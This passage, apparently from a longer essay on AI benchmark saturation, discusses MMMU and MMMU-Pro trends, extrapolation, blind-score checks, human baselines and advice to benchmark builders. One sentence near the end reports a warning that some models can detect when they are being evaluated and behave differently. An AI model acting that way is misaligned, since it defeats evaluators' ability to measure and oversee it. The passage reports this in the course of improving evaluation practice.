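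MMMU's builders didn't select questions against models, so selection didn't contribute to GPT-4V's 25.8-point gap. The gap still closed in 17 months, which shows that a gap can be real at launch and still be temporary. New models also raised the best score on VisualToolBench, which Scale Labs did filter against models, from 18.4% in the first results to 44.8%. A gap would be better evidence of a lasting limit if it persisted over several generations of models that weren't used to choose the questions.

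### Can the trend be extended?

GPT-4V scored 56.8% on MMMU in November 2023, and GPT-4o scored 69.1% in May 2024, a gain of about 2 points a month. At that rate, models would have reached the "best" students' 88.6% around March 2025. But o3 scored 82.9% in April 2025, and a year later Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 86%, still short of the students' score.

The table below extends those first two scores in three ways. The first is a straight line. The second assumes equal monthly gains in log-odds, so the score rises more slowly as it approaches 100%. The third does the same but assumes no model can score above 91%.

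| Date | Actual score | Straight line | Log-odds, limit 100% | Log-odds, limit 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | 78.2% (o1) | 77.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Apr 2025 | 82.9% (o3) | 91.7% | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Aug 2025 | 84.2% (GPT-5) | 99.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Nov 2025 | 85.4% (GPT-5.1) | 106.0% | 91.7% | 87.0% |
| Apr 2026 | 86% (Qwen 3.6 Plus) | 116.3% | 94.5% | 88.6% |

The straight line worked well for four months, coming within a point of o1's score, but by November 2025 it had passed 100%, which is impossible. The log-odds curve stayed below 100% but was more than 6 points too high by then. With a limit of 91%, the log-odds curve stayed within about 3 points throughout.

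The 91% limit comes from a rough estimate that 9% of MMMU-Pro's questions have serious faults. No one has audited all of the original MMMU in the same way. The close fit is therefore only suggestive, especially since a curve with an adjustable limit can match many slowdowns.

Hard questions would also slow the rise in scores, even if every answer key were right. GPT-4V scored 76.1% on MMMU's easy questions and 31.2% on its hard ones. If a better model gained one unit of log-odds on both, its scores would rise to 89.6% and 55.2%. A second gain of the same size would add only 6 more points on the easy questions but 22 on the hard ones. Once models answer most of the easy questions correctly, further progress depends on a smaller set of difficult ones. These may require skills that improve more slowly, in which case even assuming equal gains in log-odds would be too optimistic.

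The starting trend was also uncertain. With 900 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from GPT-4V to GPT-4o runs from about 8 to 17 points if the two runs are independent. Even at the low end of that range, the trend would have reached 88.6% by August 2025, so sampling error alone can't explain why the forecast failed.

People have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly models would improve. The paper that introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* considered it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score that year was 38.3%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, though this was still an increase of about 30 points in a year. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, concludes from recent benchmark results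 that the median expert substantially underestimates progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026).

### Does passing the baseline mean expert ability?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* expresses the best model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. This puts very different tests on one chart, but the result depends heavily on which human score the index uses. For MMMU, it compares model scores from Vals AI's run of MMMU-Pro with the 88.6% that the "best" students scored on the original MMMU. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 88.2% is 99.6% of that baseline. It would be 107% of the medium students' score, which was 82.1% on the MMMU-Pro questions they had answered.

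Dividing by the human score also makes weak models look better, because it gives them credit for guessing. A random guesser would reach 27% of the medium students' score on MMMU and 40% of the human score on BLINK, the test of judgements people make at a glance. The normalised gap avoids this by measuring progress from chance level.

A human lead can also persist on a chart simply because nobody has tested the latest models. Stanford HAI reports that, as of 2025, no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos. But the leaderboard it uses has no entry for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and its top two scores are 66.0%, from a small open model, and 65.8%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

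Even with a sound comparison, people disagree about what a closing gap measures. One view is that it tracks general capability, and the main evidence is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In outline, the index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

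expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch summarizes each model's benchmark scores with a single number, which lets it compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. If abilities on different benchmarks were unrelated, a single number per model would fit the scores badly.

Four OpenAI models rank in the same order on Epoch's index and on MMMU-Pro. Epoch puts GPT-5 nano at 140.9, o1 at between 142 and 143, GPT-5.4 mini at 149.0 and GPT-5 at 150. Their MMMU-Pro scores, as reported by Vals AI, are 70.9%, 77.4%, 79.3% and 81.5% respectively. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and the index is imprecise, with a range for GPT-5 nano of 136.0 to 146.0.

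The three models that appear in both sets of results also rank in the same order on everyday visual inference. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.6%, 89.9% and 88.8% on MMMU-Pro, and 41.2%, 30.8% and 28.4% without tools on a subset of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. All three are well above the medium students on MMMU-Pro but more than 50 points below people's overall score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. A correlation between benchmarks is therefore good evidence about which model is better, but poor evidence about whether any of them has reached human level.

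The other view is that a closing gap mostly reflects properties of the test rather than progress in visual reasoning. The clearest example is the text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions without access to the X-rays.

Newer evidence from a text-only exam suggests that the two views partly overlap. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exams for candidate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four answer options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed every question it got right at least five times. From the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

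Ovcharov then tested other models and subtracted the part of each score that came from favouring one answer letter, such as A. After this correction, four of 18 models still scored well above chance: GPT-5.6 (by 26.5 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0), GPT-5.4 (10.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.1). The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance. Ovcharov found no sign that the models had memorised the exam. More likely, the leading models can recognise which option sounds like real law.

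A more capable model can therefore also be better at answering without the skill that a test is supposed to measure. Its scores would rise on many benchmarks together, as the first view predicts, but some of the rise would come from shortcuts. The correlation alone can't show how much, though a blind test can partly do so.

Passing the human baseline on MMMU shows at most that a model answers such questions better than typical final-year students with textbooks. A claim of expertise in a field such as radiology requires results on radiologists' own cases, where the gap was much larger when models passed the students.

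### Do tests that people find easy last longer?

Exam questions suit language models well, but models have also quickly overtaken the average human score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests things that people do without training. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The human test-takers averaged 60%. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the best model score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

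Models had passed the human average by February 2026. Stanford HAI's chart for that month shows eight systems above 60%, led by Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. The best score had risen by more than 80 points in nine months, whereas the 26-point gap on MMMU took 17 months to close.

The published scores also depend on spending. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A model that needed more than that to solve the puzzles wouldn't appear, so a sudden rise in scores can reflect falling costs as well as new ability.

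ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence about vision than it looks, because models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour, while people look at the coloured squares. A model can therefore solve a puzzle without processing an image. The human average of 60% also suggests many people found the puzzles difficult, whereas people scored over 90% on BLINK, BabyVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

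Reading an analogue clock is a better example of an easy visual task. On ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock designs, people read correctly drawn clocks with 90.1% accuracy. According to Stanford HAI, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with about one to three hours for the models, depending on the model. This suggests that the models often confused the hands or misread their positions.

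Training on clocks might close this gap on the test without solving the wider problem. Stanford HAI describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but failed on photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

Older visual tests also show that a test can be easy for people and still not last long. Most of the questions in VQA needed no adult knowledge, yet models reached 85% on its successor by 2023. How long a test lasts may depend more on whether a model can put the important part of a picture into words or numbers, which is easy for ARC-AGI-2's grids and hard for a tangled line. This is only a conjecture, because most of the tests with large gaps are new and some may not have had time to saturate.

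*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found few features that reliably predict how long a benchmark lasts. It classed 29 of them as highly saturated. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Multiple-choice and open-answer tests were saturated about equally often. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last somewhat longer than others of a similar age. The study left out multimodal benchmarks, so its findings may not fully apply to visual reasoning.

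### What should testers do differently?

**Testers should report blind and chance scores beside every result.** These scores show how much of a result depends on the image. The blind score has to be measured again for each new model, since Ovcharov's exam looked clean when tested with Haiku but not with GPT-5.6. A simple chance level may not be enough. In another of Ovcharov's results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, apparently above chance, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was the right answer more often than the other letters. Shuffling the options reveals such habits.

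A blind run would cost little. Claude Fable 5.1 used about 4,800 tokens per question on MMMU-Pro. If a blind run used the same number, all 1,730 questions would cost at most about $415, even with every token priced at the model's higher output rate. Shuffling the options eight times would multiply that by eight.

**People should be tested under the same conditions as the model.** Otherwise a difference in time, reference books or answer options can look like a difference in ability. MMMU-Pro still has no scores from people who took its ten-option or screenshot versions. Testing people is much more expensive than a blind run. If three people answered each MMMU-Pro question, at four minutes per answer, the test would take about 350 hours of their time, and most of them would have to work in their own subjects. A random sample of 300 questions would take 60 hours but give less precise results.

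**Keeping some questions private** makes it harder for answers to leak into training data, but it may not make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, so they could have missed anything but a very large effect. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions like those Wang and colleagues found in MMMU-Pro. *Humanity's Last Exam* compromises, with public questions that anyone can inspect and a private set for detecting overfitting to the public ones.

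AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a summary of an international assessment of AI, warns that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently. Keeping the questions private may not prevent this, because such a model could recognise a test from its format.

**Measuring progress over time requires one fixed protocol.** ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI-2, with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context-management features. A chart that switched from the first harness to the second would show a 37-point jump with no change in the model.

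But a fixed protocol can become unfair as models change. Vals AI normally limited responses on MMMU-Pro to 8,192 tokens but doubled the limit for models that generate long reasoning before answering. The original limit might have cut off some of these models' answers, but the higher one gave them more tokens than earlier models had. Testers can handle such changes by running a few models under both settings and publishing the difference in scores.

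**Combining several benchmarks** reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them, and a combined scale such as Epoch's can continue after some of its tests saturate. But a single number doesn't show where a model is weak. For example, an average of MMMU-Pro and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* would put Claude Fable 5.1 in the middle, although it leads students on one and trails people badly on the other. Combining tests also can't remove an error that most of them share, such as questions that models can answer without the image. It makes sense to publish the separate scores and human baselines along with the combined result.

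**Prepare a replacement before the benchmark saturates.** Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. Their saturation index gives one possible rule. It compares the lead of the first model over the fifth with the standard error of that lead:

saturation index = exp( −(lead / standard error)² )

On Vals AI's final MMMU-Pro table, the first model leads the fifth by 1.68 points. Akhtar and colleagues' default calculation gives an index of about 0.94, or "very high" saturation. An index near 1 means that noise could easily account for the lead.

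That figure depends strongly on how the index counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis, so MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions count as only about 42. With the full number, the index would fall to 0.07, which they class as "low". When they switched to the full number in their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The ordinary significance test is easier to interpret. The standard error of the 1.68-point lead is about 1.03 points if the runs are independent, so the lead is not statistically significant.

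Testers can update a benchmark instead of replacing it with a completely new test. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe benchmarks that continually add questions, including ones based on events after a model's training data ends. This limits contamination, but a new batch may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare. Testers can reduce the problem by including some old questions in each batch, or by running the same models on the old and new versions for a while. Yue and colleagues published MMMU-Pro before any model had matched the medium students on MMMU, and tested GPT-4o and other models on both.
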